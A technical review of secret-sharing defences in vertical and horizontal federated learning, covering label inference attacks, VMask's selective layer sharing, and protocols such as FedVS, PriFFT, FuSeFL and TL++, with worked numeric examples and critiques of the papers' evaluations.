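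The attack needs few labels because the bottom model has already learned features useful for classification during joint training. Fu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and gave each party half of every image. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a randomly initialised bottom model.

| Known labels | Attack with the trained bottom model | Attack with a random bottom model |
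|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.54% | 11.57% |
| 40 | 80.24% | 16.98% |
| 320 | 85.44% | 32.86% |

These accuracies are for the training pictures. On new pictures, the attack with 40 labels reached 62.99%. The paper suggests that a company could buy a few dozen labels from its own employees. The attacker follows the training protocol, so the bank has nothing to detect. In an active version, the attacker speeds up its own model's learning so that the joint model relies on it more, which raised the accuracy with 40 labels to 84.84%.

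The original attack is semi-supervised: the attacker trains on the labels it knows and on its guesses for its other examples. Tan and colleagues describe this attack, but in their experiments the attacker trains only on the labels it knows, so it is probably weaker than the original.

### Which layers the attacker needs

Tan and colleagues first measured how much of the bottom model the attacker can lose before the attack fails. They trained two-party models in the ordinary way, replaced some of the attacker's layers with random numbers and ran the attack with 20 known labels per class. For LeNet5 on handwritten digits, replacing layer 1 reduced the attack accuracy to 54.81%, while replacing layer 5 left it at 83.73%. They say this is because the first layers detect basic features that all later layers depend on, so an attacker without them has to retrain the whole network.

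They also replaced layers in pairs:

| Network | Layers 1 and 2 | Layers 1 and 3 | Layers 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP3 (fully connected) | 62.76% | 62.52% | 67.90% |
| LeNet5 | 56.45% | 57.26% | 62.07% |
| VGG13 | 24.28% | 23.92% | 24.66% |
| ResNet18 | 50.43% | 27.71% | 68.15% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing non-adjacent layers is better, but only the ResNet18 result supports this. For the other networks, the first two columns differ by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. In LeNet5, replacing a second layer made no measurable difference because replacing layer 1 alone had already brought the attacker down to 54.81%. The results show that some layers matter far more than others and that the best choice depends on the network.

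### One epoch of VMask

Putting random numbers into the retailer's layers would also ruin the joint model. Secret-sharing the layers leaves the retailer with equally useless numbers, but the two companies can still compute the correct output together.

To choose the layers, the bank estimates the gradients of the retailer's weights, which it cannot see. It does this with a shadow model, a stand-in for the retailer's bottom model with the same architecture and starting weights. The bank trains the shadow model on a small auxiliary data set. It also sets a privacy budget, the highest attack accuracy it will accept.

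Before training starts, the companies share layer 1, because on an easy task the bottom model can leak labels after a single epoch (one pass through the data). Each epoch then goes as follows:

1. **Share and reopen layers.** The retailer splits the weights of each newly selected layer into two shares and sends one to the bank. If a layer no longer needs protection, the bank returns its share and the retailer adds the two together. In both cases, the bank first adds a small random number to each weight in its share.
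2. **Train the joint model.** For a shared layer, the companies split the input into shares, compute the layer together and open the output to the retailer. They do the same with gradients in the backward pass and update the weights on shares. The retailer computes its other layers in plaintext.
3. **Train the shadow model.** The bank does this alone, in plaintext, and keeps the top model fixed.
4. **Rank the layers.** For each linear layer j, the bank updates the accumulated gradient norm G_j = Σ_t |∇θ_j,t|. Here ∇θ_j,t is the gradient for that layer of the shadow model in epoch t, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
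5. **Simulate the attack.** The bank runs model completion on the shadow model. If the accuracy is above the budget, it replaces the layer with the largest G_j with random numbers and attacks again, then adds the layer with the next largest G_j, and so on. It stops when the accuracy is within the budget or no layers remain. The companies share the replaced layers in the next epoch.

The published algorithm for the second step seems incomplete. Each company multiplies its share of the input by its share of the weights, and the companies add the two results. This omits the cross terms x₀w₁ and x₁w₀, so the output is wrong. The working system presumably uses multiplication triples, which the paper introduces in its background section.

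### A worked example

Suppose the bottom model has five layers, the companies currently share layers 1 and 4, and the budget is 30%. At the end of the epoch, the bank updates its totals (all numbers here are invented):

| Layer | Previous total | This epoch's gradient norm | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| 4 | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

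The bank attacks the intact shadow model and gets 62% of the labels right. It randomises layer 1, which has the largest total, and the attack's accuracy falls to 41%. It then randomises layer 3 as well, which lowers the accuracy to 27%, and stops. In the next epoch, layer 1 stays shared, the retailer shares layer 3, and the companies reopen layer 4.

If a weight in layer 3 is 0.50, the retailer might keep 3.20 as its share and send −2.70 to the bank. The bank adds noise of 0.01 and holds −2.69. The true weight is now 0.51, which the retailer does not know.

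In a variant called VMask-AS, a layer that is secret-shared stays secret-shared. In this example, VMask-AS would keep layers 1 and 4 shared and add layer 3 only if the simulated attack still scored above 30%.

### How well the noise hides a layer

The noise is necessary because the retailer knows a layer's weights when it is shared. In every batch, the retailer also sees the layer's input X and the gradient dZ for the layer's output. It can use these to compute the weight gradient XᵀdZ and update its copy of the layer. Tan and colleagues recognise this risk. With their noise, the retailer's copy differs from the true weights by whatever the bank added.

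That difference may be too small to protect the layer. All their experiments set the noise to 0.01, which is most likely its standard deviation. LeNet5's first-layer filters usually cover 25 pixels. VMask uses PyTorch, which by default gives filters of that size starting weights with a standard deviation of about 0.12. A copy with errors a tenth of that size would probably still detect the same features. The noise matters more in wide layers, which have smaller weights.

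The experiments do not test an attacker that tracks the weights in this way. The reported attack accuracies therefore apply to a retailer that does not try to recover the shared layers, although the threat model assumes it will. The retailer might also solve for a layer's weights from that layer's inputs and outputs.

A malicious retailer could skip the sharing step. Tan and colleagues suggest distributing VMask as a compiled program to hide its internal state from the retailer. This would make cheating harder, but the program would still run on the retailer's machine, where a determined engineer could inspect its memory.

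### What the privacy budget means

The term "privacy budget" usually belongs to differential privacy, where it refers to a number ε in a mathematical guarantee. Applied to labels, the guarantee compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one customer's label. For a training method M and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

This holds for every customer and against every attack that uses the results. VMask's budget is only a target for the average accuracy of one simulated attack. A budget of 25% gives no assurance to any particular customer, because the attacker might be almost certain about some labels and guess the rest.

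Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, make this objection to tests of membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. A hypothetical "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the data but protects everyone else perfectly would pass the usual tests if the data set were large enough. They also re-examined five real defences, using attacks adapted to each one and aimed at the most vulnerable records, and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude. Their experiments do not cover label inference, but the same problems can arise whenever a privacy score averages the results of one fixed attack.

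Differential privacy would not solve the bank's problem either. It limits how much including a customer's label in the training data helps an attacker, but a good fraud model can predict that label from the customer's purchases anyway. Tan and colleagues tested a differentially private method for protecting labels, with ε = 3. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker still reached 57.56%, and the joint model's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 89.28%.

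### When the attack exceeds the budget

In tests with several budgets on CIFAR-10, the real attack's score always stayed below the budget. The main experiments all use a budget of 25%, and the attack score exceeded it in nine of the 15 combinations of network and data.

Some of these budgets were impossible to meet. On TabMNIST, a version of the handwritten digits flattened into tables, an attacker with a random bottom model already reached 41.35%. For a yes-or-no label such as fraud, guessing is right half the time when the two classes are equally common. If the budget is below what the attacker can achieve alone, VMask shares every layer it can and still misses the target.

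The TabMNIST result also suggests that the simulation underestimates the real attack. An epoch of VMask took 6.2 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds when every layer was shared, so the bank must often have stopped before sharing every layer. It stops only when the simulated attack scores 25% or less, yet the real attack on the finished model reached 42.85%. One likely reason is that the simulated attacker trains for only 20 epochs and the real one for 50.

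### Attack results on five architectures

Tan and colleagues tested VMask with five architectures on 13 image, tabular and text data sets. In most of the image tests, the attacker knew four labels per class. The table gives averages over three data sets for each network, in percentage points. The last two columns show how far the attack score exceeded that of an attacker with a random bottom model.

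| Network | Change in joint model's accuracy | Attack without protection | Attack with VMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP3 | −0.06 | +20.89 | +0.79 |
| LeNet5 | −0.19 | +36.58 | −0.51 |
| VGG13 | −0.08 | +46.04 | +0.82 |
| ResNet18 | −0.34 | +44.43 | +3.41 |
| DistilBERT | −0.09 | +28.50 | +8.12 |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the attack accuracy fell from 72.87% to 17.52%, compared with 16.87% for a random bottom model. Among other defences on the same task, adding noise to the gradients left the attack accuracy at 71.29%. Removing the smaller gradient entries left it at 49.44% and reduced the joint model's accuracy by 2.7 points.

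The average for LeNet5 is slightly below the random baseline. When the researchers shared all the linear layers of ResNet18, the attack scored 5.85 points below the baseline. They take such results as a sign that a partly hidden model is even harder to fine-tune than a random one. But a real attacker could get back to the baseline by discarding its useless shares and starting with a fresh network, so lower scores show that the tested attacker was not making the best use of what it had.

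The largest remaining leak was in DistilBERT. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the attacker's AUC fell from 93.45% to 57.65%, where guessing gives 50%. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, the attack accuracy was 28.47%, against 19.55% for a random bottom model. The leak probably remained because VMask could choose layers only from the first two of DistilBERT's six attention blocks. When the researchers shared all the layers, the attack scored 0.39 points below the baseline.

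The random baseline may also be too low for DistilBERT. Its pretrained weights are public, so an attacker could fill the hidden layers with the published values and fine-tune from there. The comparison with randomly initialised models does not measure how well this attack would work.

The attack weakens when more parties divide the features, because each bottom model learns from fewer of them. With ten parties on TabMNIST, the attack reached only 19.82% without protection, slightly below the 20.52% for a random bottom model, so no defense was needed. With four parties on CIFAR-10, each of the three passive parties could still infer 52–57% of the labels, which VMask reduced to 15–17%.

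### How much time selective sharing saves

The times below are for one training epoch on a local network with a measured speed of 836 megabits per second.

| Network and data | Unprotected | VMask | All layers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP3, TabMNIST | 1.9 s | 6.2 s | 9.3 s |
| LeNet5, pictures of clothing | 4.1 s | 23 s | 31 s |
| VGG13, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 s | 150 s | 280 s |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 14 s | 318.6 s | 536.7 s |
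| DistilBERT, TREC | 80 s | 120 s | 180 s |

Training ResNet18 with only selected layers secret-shared took 41% less time than sharing all of them, but was still about 23 times slower than training without protection. The gap would be larger over a long-distance connection.

Tan and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's much smaller slowdown (1.8 times over the whole training run) to the model's large amount of ordinary computation, compared with which the communication for sharing is small. Sharing only two attention blocks must also help. Sharing all the layers took about 2.8 times as long as unprotected training, so the bank could have closed the remaining leak by accepting a training time about 60% longer than VMask's.

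The paper names a trusted third party and oblivious transfer as possible sources of multiplication triples but does not specify which one the timed system used. Without a third party, making the triples could take longer than the training itself, as it did in SecureML.

### Choosing layers at random

Tan and colleagues tested VMask's selection method against a version that shares the same number of layers in each epoch but picks them at random. On CIFAR-10, random selection left the attacker at 65.30% for ResNet18 and 59.20% for VGG13, compared with 17.52% and 15.29% under VMask's selection. For LeNet5, however, random selection was about as good, ending only 0.08 points above the random-model baseline on average.

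This comparison shows that the choice of layers matters in deep image networks, but it doesn't show that the bank needs gradient norms to choose them. Layer 1 had by far the largest accumulated gradient norm in both VGG13 and ResNet18, followed by layer 3, and a random selection from a deep network will often miss layer 1. Always sharing layers 1 and 3 might work just as well and would need no ranking, but the researchers did not test this during training.

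The theoretical argument for the ranking is that changing a layer's weights by Δθ changes the loss by roughly the gradient times Δθ. Layers with larger accumulated gradients over the whole training run should therefore affect the loss more. This assumes the weights of every layer change by the same amount. The argument also concerns the joint model's loss, while the attack depends on how easily the attacker can retrain a missing layer. The pair tests on ResNet18 are better evidence, since sharing layers 1 and 3 weakened the attack far more than sharing layers 1 and 2.

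The ranking can also lead to a poor choice. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the attacker scored 42.92% against VMask-AS, compared with 25.98% against the standard version. VMask-AS keeps every selected layer shared, so sharing more layers does not guarantee a weaker attack. It also took longer in the ResNet18 timing test.

### The auxiliary data

The bank has to know the architecture of the retailer's bottom model, which the companies can agree on in advance. It also needs auxiliary examples with the same kinds of features as the retailer's data, typically numbering 1% to 5% of the retailer's examples. Tan and colleagues suggest buying them on a data marketplace or using retailer records that have no match at the bank.

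Unmatched records would be hard to use because the bank needs labels to train the shadow model and simulate the attack, and it does not know whether a person who was never its customer committed fraud. The suggestion works better for records that failed to match for technical reasons, such as incompatible ID formats, if the bank can find their labels some other way.

The researchers made auxiliary data for their experiments by flipping and cropping images or by inserting and deleting words. These examples seem to be altered copies from the experiments' own data sets, so they probably resemble the retailer's data more closely than any data the bank could buy.

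With too little auxiliary data, the shadow model is inaccurate and the simulated attack performs poorly, so the bank underestimates the leak and shares fewer layers. For LeNet5 on handwritten digits, 64 examples per class were enough to keep the real attack's accuracy at 35%, within a budget of 40%. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 256 examples per class kept it at 29%, within a budget of 30%. VMask also stayed within the 30% budget when the auxiliary data covered only four of the ten classes, with the attack at 26.74%. When heavy noise reduced the shadow model's accuracy to 14.39%, the attack reached 22.5%.

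The researchers also took auxiliary data from other data sets. When they used pictures of clothing to protect a model for handwritten digits, the attack reached 43.37%, compared with 37.67% for a random bottom model. When they used digits to protect a model for clothing, the attack reached 43.57%, slightly below the 45.37% for a random bottom model. The shadow model in this second case was right only 9.07% of the time, no better than guessing, so an accurate estimate of the leak can hardly explain the good protection.

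VMask did well when CIFAR-10 served as auxiliary data for CINIC-10, and vice versa. But CINIC-10 is an extended version of CIFAR-10 and contains its images, so this result is weak evidence that unrelated data would be good enough, although Tan and colleagues present the two as completely different tasks.

The shadow model also creates a risk for the retailer. The method for training it comes from an attack by Gao and Zhang, in which a server copies the function of a client's model and steals the client's data. A bank that runs VMask has the shadow model, the main tool for this attack, on its own machine and can use it without breaking the training protocol.

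### An attack without known labels

VMask measures only the risk from model completion. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a label inference attack that needs no labelled examples. The retailer groups its customers by their features and tries every way of assigning labels to the groups. For each assignment, it trains a simulated model for one round and compares the gradients with those from the first round of real training. The assignment with the most similar gradients is probably the correct one.

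Ten classes have 10! = 3,628,800 possible assignments, while a yes-or-no label has only two. Jiang and colleagues split the task into comparisons between two classes, which reduces the number of trials so that it grows with the cube of the number of classes.

This attack does not start from a trained bottom model, so hiding the trained weights may not stop it. But it requires features that fall into natural groups matching the labels. Photographs of different objects plausibly do, but fraudulent customers may not form a clear group in the retailer's data.

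### Moving the cut layer instead

In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that model completion is less dangerous than it looks. In their view, bottom models mainly learn the structure of the features, and the attack succeeds only when that structure happens to match the labels. To test this, they labeled images of handwritten digits as odd or even instead of by digit. The reported attack accuracy fell from 93.90% to 18.66%.

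This drop comes from how they scale the scores. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they divide the accuracy on the new task by its guessing rate of 50% and multiply by the original task's 10%. Even a perfect attack would score only 20% on this scale. A score of 18.66% means the attacker got 93.3% of the odd-or-even labels right, so the attack was almost exactly as accurate as before.

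Their proposed defence does not have this problem, because they test it on the original tasks. They move the cut layer closer to the input, so that the bank runs more of the network and the retailer's bottom model learns less about the labels. Moving it by three layers had the following effect on model completion:

| Data | Attack before | Attack after |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.46% | 93.90% |
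| CIFAR-10 | 43.22% | 29.20% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.75% | 26.48% |
| House numbers | 83.94% | 64.53% |
| Traffic signs | 79.82% | 64.65% |

The joint model's accuracy hardly changed, and the method needs no cryptography. But the attack still did much better than guessing on every data set. Liu, Xu and colleagues also warn that a shorter bottom model could let the bank infer more about the retailer's features from the retailer's outputs, and they advise against moving the cut too far. VMask leaves the cut where it is, so the bank still receives the output of the full bottom model.

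## Secret sharing among many clients and in language-model fine-tuning

The designs so far mostly involve a few companies that hold different features. Suppose instead that fifty hospitals hold the same kinds of records about different patients and want to train one diagnostic model. This is horizontal federated learning, where the usual protection is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates but not any single update.

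### Secure aggregation

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 4, 9 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +30 (with B), +75 (with C) | 9 |
| B | 9 | −30 (with A), +50 (with C) | 29 |
| C | 2 | −75 (with A), −50 (with B) | 77 |

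The three numbers add up to 115, which is 15 modulo 100, the sum of the updates. The masks cancel out.

Secure aggregation is fast because training needs no cryptography and a masked update is about as large as an ordinary one. But every hospital still holds the whole model in plaintext. You et al. object to this on behalf of developers who have spent heavily on a model and do not want to give it away. Secret-sharing a layer's computation can hide the weights even from the parties that train them.

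The masks also cause a problem when a hospital drops out. If C goes offline after the hospitals agree on the masks, 75 and 50 stay in the sum, so the other hospitals need a way to recover C's masks without C. Additive shares would not work for this because recovery requires all of them.

### Threshold sharing

In threshold sharing, a chosen number of shares is enough to recover the secret. The standard method, invented by Adi Shamir, hides the secret in a polynomial. To share the number 5 among four parties so that any two can recover it, the owner draws a random slope, say 40, and gives party i the value 5 + 40i modulo the prime 101. Each share is a point on a line, so any two shares determine the line, and its value at 0 is the secret. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because exactly one line connects that point to each possible secret.

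The parties can also multiply. Suppose they hold shares of 7 on the line 7 + 30i, and each multiplies its own two shares:

| Party | Share of 5 | Share of 7 | Product modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 37 | 49 |
| 2 | 85 | 67 | 39 |
| 3 | 24 | 97 | 5 |
| 4 | 64 | 26 | 48 |

The products lie on a parabola whose value at 0 is 35, and any three points determine a parabola. The first three parties' products, for example, give 3·49 − 3·39 + 5 = 35. The parties needed no multiplication triple and exchanged no messages, and the fourth could have been offline. However, multiplying two such products would give a polynomial of degree 4, which takes five points to determine, and there are only four parties.

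### FedVS: finishing without the slow clients

Li, Yao and Liu (2023), in *FedVS*, use this kind of multiplication for vertical federated learning with many clients. In ordinary training, the server needs every client's bottom-model output before it can continue, so one slow client delays everyone. In FedVS, the clients hold shares of one another's data and bottom models, so the fast ones can do the work of the slow ones:

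1. Before training, each client sends every other client a share of its features.
2. In each round, each client also sends every other client a share of its current weights.
3. Every client multiplies the feature shares it holds by the matching weight shares, adds up the results for all clients and sends the total to the server.
4. Once enough totals have arrived, the server interpolates the polynomial and obtains the sum of all the bottom models' outputs, including those of the slow clients.
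5. The server, which holds the labels, runs the top model in plaintext and sends all clients the gradient. Each client updates its own weights.

Two settings, T and K, determine how many clients the server must wait for. T is the number of clients that can pool their shares without learning anything about the others' data or weights. K is the number of blocks into which each client divides its data. The polynomial passes through all K blocks and T random blocks, so each share is 1/K as large as the data. The shared polynomials have degree K + T − 1 and their products have twice that degree, so the server needs 2(K + T − 1) + 1 totals.

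With 28 clients, as in one of the experiments, and T = 1, this gives:

| K | Totals needed | Slow clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 |

A larger K gives each client smaller shares and therefore less computation. Li and colleagues found that training was fastest with a small K when random delays dominated and with a large K when computation did. Protecting against more colluding clients also makes the server wait for more answers, so raising T from 1 to 6 slowed the rise in accuracy.

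FedVS requires the bottom models to be polynomials, which rules out ReLU. The clients instead use a simplified polynomial network, which raises each feature to the powers 1 to D, multiplies each power by its own weight matrix and adds the results. Each client computes the powers before sharing its data, which leaves only one multiplication on shares, whatever the value of D. But the bottom model never multiplies or compares two different features, so it cannot, for example, relate a customer's purchases to the number of items they returned. The top model has to learn such relationships from the summed outputs.

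The restriction reduces accuracy slightly. On pictures of clothing divided among four clients, with the image network VGG13 as the top model, the results were:

| Bottom model | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 88.19% | 88.31% | 88.49% |
| Fully connected | 88.35% | 88.60% | 88.70% |
| Convolutional | 90.48% | 90.79% | 91.53% |

The polynomial models almost match fully connected ones but trail convolutional ones by two to three points.

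To compare speed, Li and colleagues plot accuracy over time on six data sets. On the four image and multi-view sets, FedVS was more accurate than every alternative throughout. On the two tabular sets, ignoring slow clients or updating without waiting for them worked better at first, but FedVS eventually overtook both.

These times come from simulated delays on a single machine. Half of the clients had an average delay of 0.2 seconds, and the other half had an average delay between 1 and 2 seconds. With 28 clients, the third answer would arrive after about 0.04 seconds on average and the last after about 5 seconds, so a scheme that needs only three answers waits far less than one that needs all 28.

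But every client, however slow, must also send out new weight shares in every round. The simulation divides the delay for this step by the batch size, which is 256 for the clothing pictures, on the reasoning that preparing the shares takes far less computation than processing a batch. The shorter delay is plausible for a client with a slow processor, but a slow connection would delay both steps and remove most of the advantage. The server could leave out clients whose weight shares are missing, but it would then lose their features for that round.

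FedVS's privacy proofs show that any one client's total reveals nothing about that client's data or model, but they do not cover what the server learns by combining the totals. Combining them gives the server the sum of the outputs in plaintext and the rest of the polynomial, whose coefficients mix data, weights and random masks. Protocols of this type usually hide those coefficients by adding a random sharing of zero to each total, but FedVS does not. Each client also keeps its own bottom model and receives the gradient in plaintext, so FedVS does not protect against the label inference attacks that VMask and BlindFL address.

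### PriFFT: sharing only the trainable end of a language model

A language model has far too many weights for every client to hold shares of every other client's copy, so PriFFT (You et al.) freezes almost all of the model and secret-shares the small part it trains. The frozen part, the backbone, is public. The trainable part consists of the pooler, a layer that turns the backbone's output into a summary of the text, and the classifier, which makes the prediction.

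In each round, the server splits the trainable weights into two shares and sends one to the client. The client splits a batch of inputs and labels in the same way and sends one share to the server. The client and server then compute the prediction, loss and gradients on the shares, using multiplication triples for matrix products and function secret sharing for comparisons. A trusted dealer supplies the randomness that both methods need.

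If each client returned its share of the gradient unmasked, the server could add its own share and recover that client's gradient. The clients mask their shares by secure aggregation, so the server learns only the average over all clients. The server then updates the trainable weights in plaintext. It owns the model and knows its weights throughout, while the clients never see the trained part.

The reported traffic suggests that the backbone never runs on shares. For BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights, each additional example in a batch adds about 0.64 MB of traffic, of which about 0.5 MB comes from applying the pooler's activation function to its 768 outputs. Running the backbone's twelve blocks on shares would add far more, because they perform hundreds of thousands of nonlinear operations per sentence. Most likely, the client runs the public backbone on its own text in plaintext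 and secret-shares only the output. If so, the hidden weights make up about half a percent of the model.

### Squares, exponentials and division

The pooler uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the classifier uses softmax. Both need exponentials and a division, which PriFFT computes with the repeated squaring and repeated correction described earlier. It saves traffic on each squaring. To square x, the parties open x + r for a random mask r, and the dealer has given them shares of r and r². Since

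x² = (x + r)² − 2r(x + r) + r²,

each party can compute its share of the answer locally. With x = 5 and r = 11, the parties see 16 and get 256 − 352 + 121 = 25. Multiplying x by itself with an ordinary triple would mean opening two masked values instead of one. The saving does not really depend on function secret sharing, because a triple with u = v gives the same formula.

Suppose the classifier produces the scores 1 and 2. With eight squarings, e¹ comes out as 2.713 instead of 2.718, and e² as 7.332 instead of 7.389. The parties add these to get 10.045, then compute its reciprocal. Repeating the correction step from an initial guess of 0.01 gives 0.019, 0.034, 0.057, 0.081, 0.096, 0.0994 and 0.0996. The last value is correct to four decimal places. The second probability is 0.730, compared with an exact value of 0.731.

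The starting guess must have the same sign as the number to be inverted. If the parties don't know the sign, they need a secure comparison first. Softmax and tanh always divide by a positive number, so PriFFT can skip the comparison for these functions.

### PriFFT's measured results

You et al. tested nine versions of five language models (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and DeBERTa) on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They compared two ways of truncating products, one that requires messages between the parties and one that doesn't, and a version built on the older protocol ABY2.0. The table shows results for BERT-base on SST-2, with 32 examples per step, a GPU and a fast local network.

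| Method | Traffic per step | Time per step | Traffic per pass | Time per pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | – | – | – | – | 85.13% |
| PriFFT, truncation with messages | 192 MB | 1.41 s | 384 GB | 45 min | 84.21% |
| PriFFT, mostly local truncation | 39 MB | 0.58 s | 70 GB | 19 min | 83.72% |
| ABY2.0 | 786 MB | 3.15 s | 1.59 TB | 110 min | – |

The figures for a full pass come from runs with one client and the server, so they do not show how PriFFT performs with many clients, each of which must compute jointly with the server. Openings of masked values account for nearly all the reported traffic, so it seems to exclude the dealer's material.

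You et al. claim a 20-fold reduction in traffic with less than 1% loss of accuracy. However, the 20-fold reduction comes from the version with mostly local truncation, which scored 1.4 to 3.6 points below plaintext on the three tasks measured by accuracy. Truncation with messages lost 0.8 to 2.5 points. They suggest using local truncation early in training and switching to the more precise method near the end.

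Freezing the backbone reduces accuracy more than the secure arithmetic does. BERT-base normally exceeds 90% on SST-2 when all its weights are trained, but here it reached 85% even in plaintext. On RTE, a yes-or-no task, RoBERTa-base reached only 54.87% in plaintext and 51.94% with mostly local truncation.

### When a frozen layer still needs hidden activations

A public frozen layer has no weights to hide and needs no weight gradient. If it is linear, it can also process hidden inputs with little overhead. Suppose an activation of 5 is split into the shares 200 and 61 modulo 256, and the public weight is 3. One party computes 600, which is 88 modulo 256, and the other computes 183. These add up to 271, which is 15 modulo 256. The parties need no multiplication triple or messages to do this.

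Whether the activations must be hidden depends on which layers come before the layer and who computes them. In PriFFT, only public layers come before the pooler, and the client runs them on its own text, so it learns nothing new from their outputs. If the server ran those layers instead, the client would have to hide the activations to protect its text.

When secret trainable weights sit inside the backbone, all later activations must stay hidden too, even in layers whose own weights are public. Adapters, for example, are small trainable layers inserted between frozen ones. LoRA, a common variant, adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix W. An activation that has passed through a secret adapter carries information about the adapter's weights, and a client that saw enough such activations could work out those weights, as in the attack by Xie and colleagues.

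The later layers then have to compute their nonlinear functions on shares, and the backward pass has to go through every frozen layer above the lowest adapter. Multiplying gradients by public weights is easy, but the derivatives of softmax and the activation functions depend on hidden values. When all the trainable weights are at the end, as in PriFFT, the backward pass stops before reaching the backbone.

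In the protocol of Xie and colleagues, one training step with added weights inside the model required 25.9 GB of traffic and about a minute on a local network. A PriFFT step for BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, required 0.06 GB and 0.73 seconds. The experiments differ in other ways, but most of the gap probably comes from keeping the backbone's nonlinear functions out of the secure part. Prompt tuning has the same difficulty as adapters, because the learned prefix enters at the start of the model and affects everything after it.

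Adapters can still reduce traffic in the shared layers. In PriFFT, the traffic that does not depend on batch size is about 19 MB per step for BERT-base, which matches the traffic needed to open the masked 768 × 768 pooler matrix twice. If the pooler's original weights stayed public and the parties trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter, they would have 12,288 secret weights instead of 589,824, and the fixed traffic would fall to about 0.4 MB per step.

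### FuSeFL: clients train in pairs

PriFFT's server is a bottleneck because it must take part in a secure computation with every client. The federated version of AriaNN has the same bottleneck, where a server with 16 processor threads has to train with 64 clients in four groups of 16. *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) moves the secure training from the server to the clients.

FuSeFL secret-shares the whole model, not selected layers. Two aggregation servers each hold one share of the model. In every round, the clients form pairs, and each server sends its share to one member of each pair. The two clients exchange shares of their data and train the model together with AriaNN's protocol. Each client then returns its share of the trained model to the server that sent the original share, and the servers average the shares from all pairs. No client or server sees the model or another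 client's data.

If the two clients in a pair colluded, they could combine their shares and read the model and each other's data. FuSeFL tries to prevent this by keeping partners anonymous. One of the two servers is trusted and forwards all messages between partners. It also assigns new partners every round, avoiding pairs with a high risk score, such as companies under the same owner. This makes collusion harder to arrange, but two clients that suspect they are partners could still exchange information outside the system.

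The clients can train serially or in parallel. In the serial mode, a pair trains one model on the first client's data and then on the second's. In the parallel mode, it trains a separate model on each client's data at the same time and averages the models. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini compared both modes using three networks on handwritten digits divided among 16 clients. Network 1 is fully connected, and the other two are small convolutional networks.

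| Method | Network 1 | Network 2 | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AriaNN, pooled data | 98.00% | 98.40% | 99.20% |
| AriaNN, federated | 96.40% | 97.80% | 99.00% |
| FuSeFL, parallel | 96.40% | 97.80% | 99.00% |
| FuSeFL, serial | 97.20% | 98.40% | 99.20% |

The serial mode does slightly better because each model is trained on two clients' data before averaging. FuSeFL also halves the memory the server needs, since it stores one model per pair of clients.

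For 16,000 clients with 46 MB of data each, the paper reports training up to 13.6 times faster than federated AriaNN. It also reports training up to 9.6 times faster than WW-FL, in which clients send shares of their data to clusters of outside servers. All experiments ran on one four-core machine, so the figures for thousands of clients are almost certainly projections.

The speedup also assumes that every client has a computer fast enough for secure training, which may be true of hospitals and banks but not of phones. Communication took about twice as long as in federated AriaNN and 32 times as long as in WW-FL, because messages between partners pass through the trusted server. With enough clients, that server's connection could become the new bottleneck.

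### TL++: sharing the cut-layer values

*TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026) returns to sharing only part of the network. Its clients hold the same kinds of data about different people, as in the hospital example, but each runs only the layers before the cut. A coordinating server chooses every batch from all clients' records, so the combined gradient equals the one from training on pooled data. This avoids a common problem in federated learning, where clients with very different data pull the model in different directions.

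In the secure mode, each client splits its cut-layer activations into two additive shares. It sends one to the coordinating server and the other to a helper that must not collude with the server. The server and the helper each run the remaining layers on their own share. The server then adds the two outputs, compares the predictions with the labels, which it knows, and sends the output gradient to the helper.

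This method uses no multiplication triples or secure comparisons, so it is correct only if the remaining layers are linear. For example, if the shares are 1 and −2, the activation is −1 and ReLU should give 0, but applying ReLU to each share and adding the results gives 1. In the image network tested, cut 3 is the only suitable cut. It leaves a single linear layer with about 5,000 weights on the servers, while the clients run the other 3.2 million weights in plaintext.

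The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The traffic per batch of 128 images from ten clients is calculated, not measured.

| Method | Accuracy | Traffic per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Training on pooled data | 92.03% | – |
| Ordinary federated averaging | 74.56% | 273 MB |
| TL++ without sharing, early cut | 91.41% | 20.9 MB |
| TL++ with sharing, early cut (not exact) | 90.36% | 64.2 MB |
| TL++ with sharing, cut 3 (exact) | 90.93% | 560 MB |

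Exact sharing needs so much traffic because the clients must synchronise nearly the whole network after every batch. The activations are only 512 numbers per image.

TL++ also fails to hide the cut-layer gradient from the servers. For a linear layer, this gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the layer's weights, and each server has both of these. In the method as described, each server computes the entire gradient, so the two supposed shares are identical and their sum is twice the correct value.

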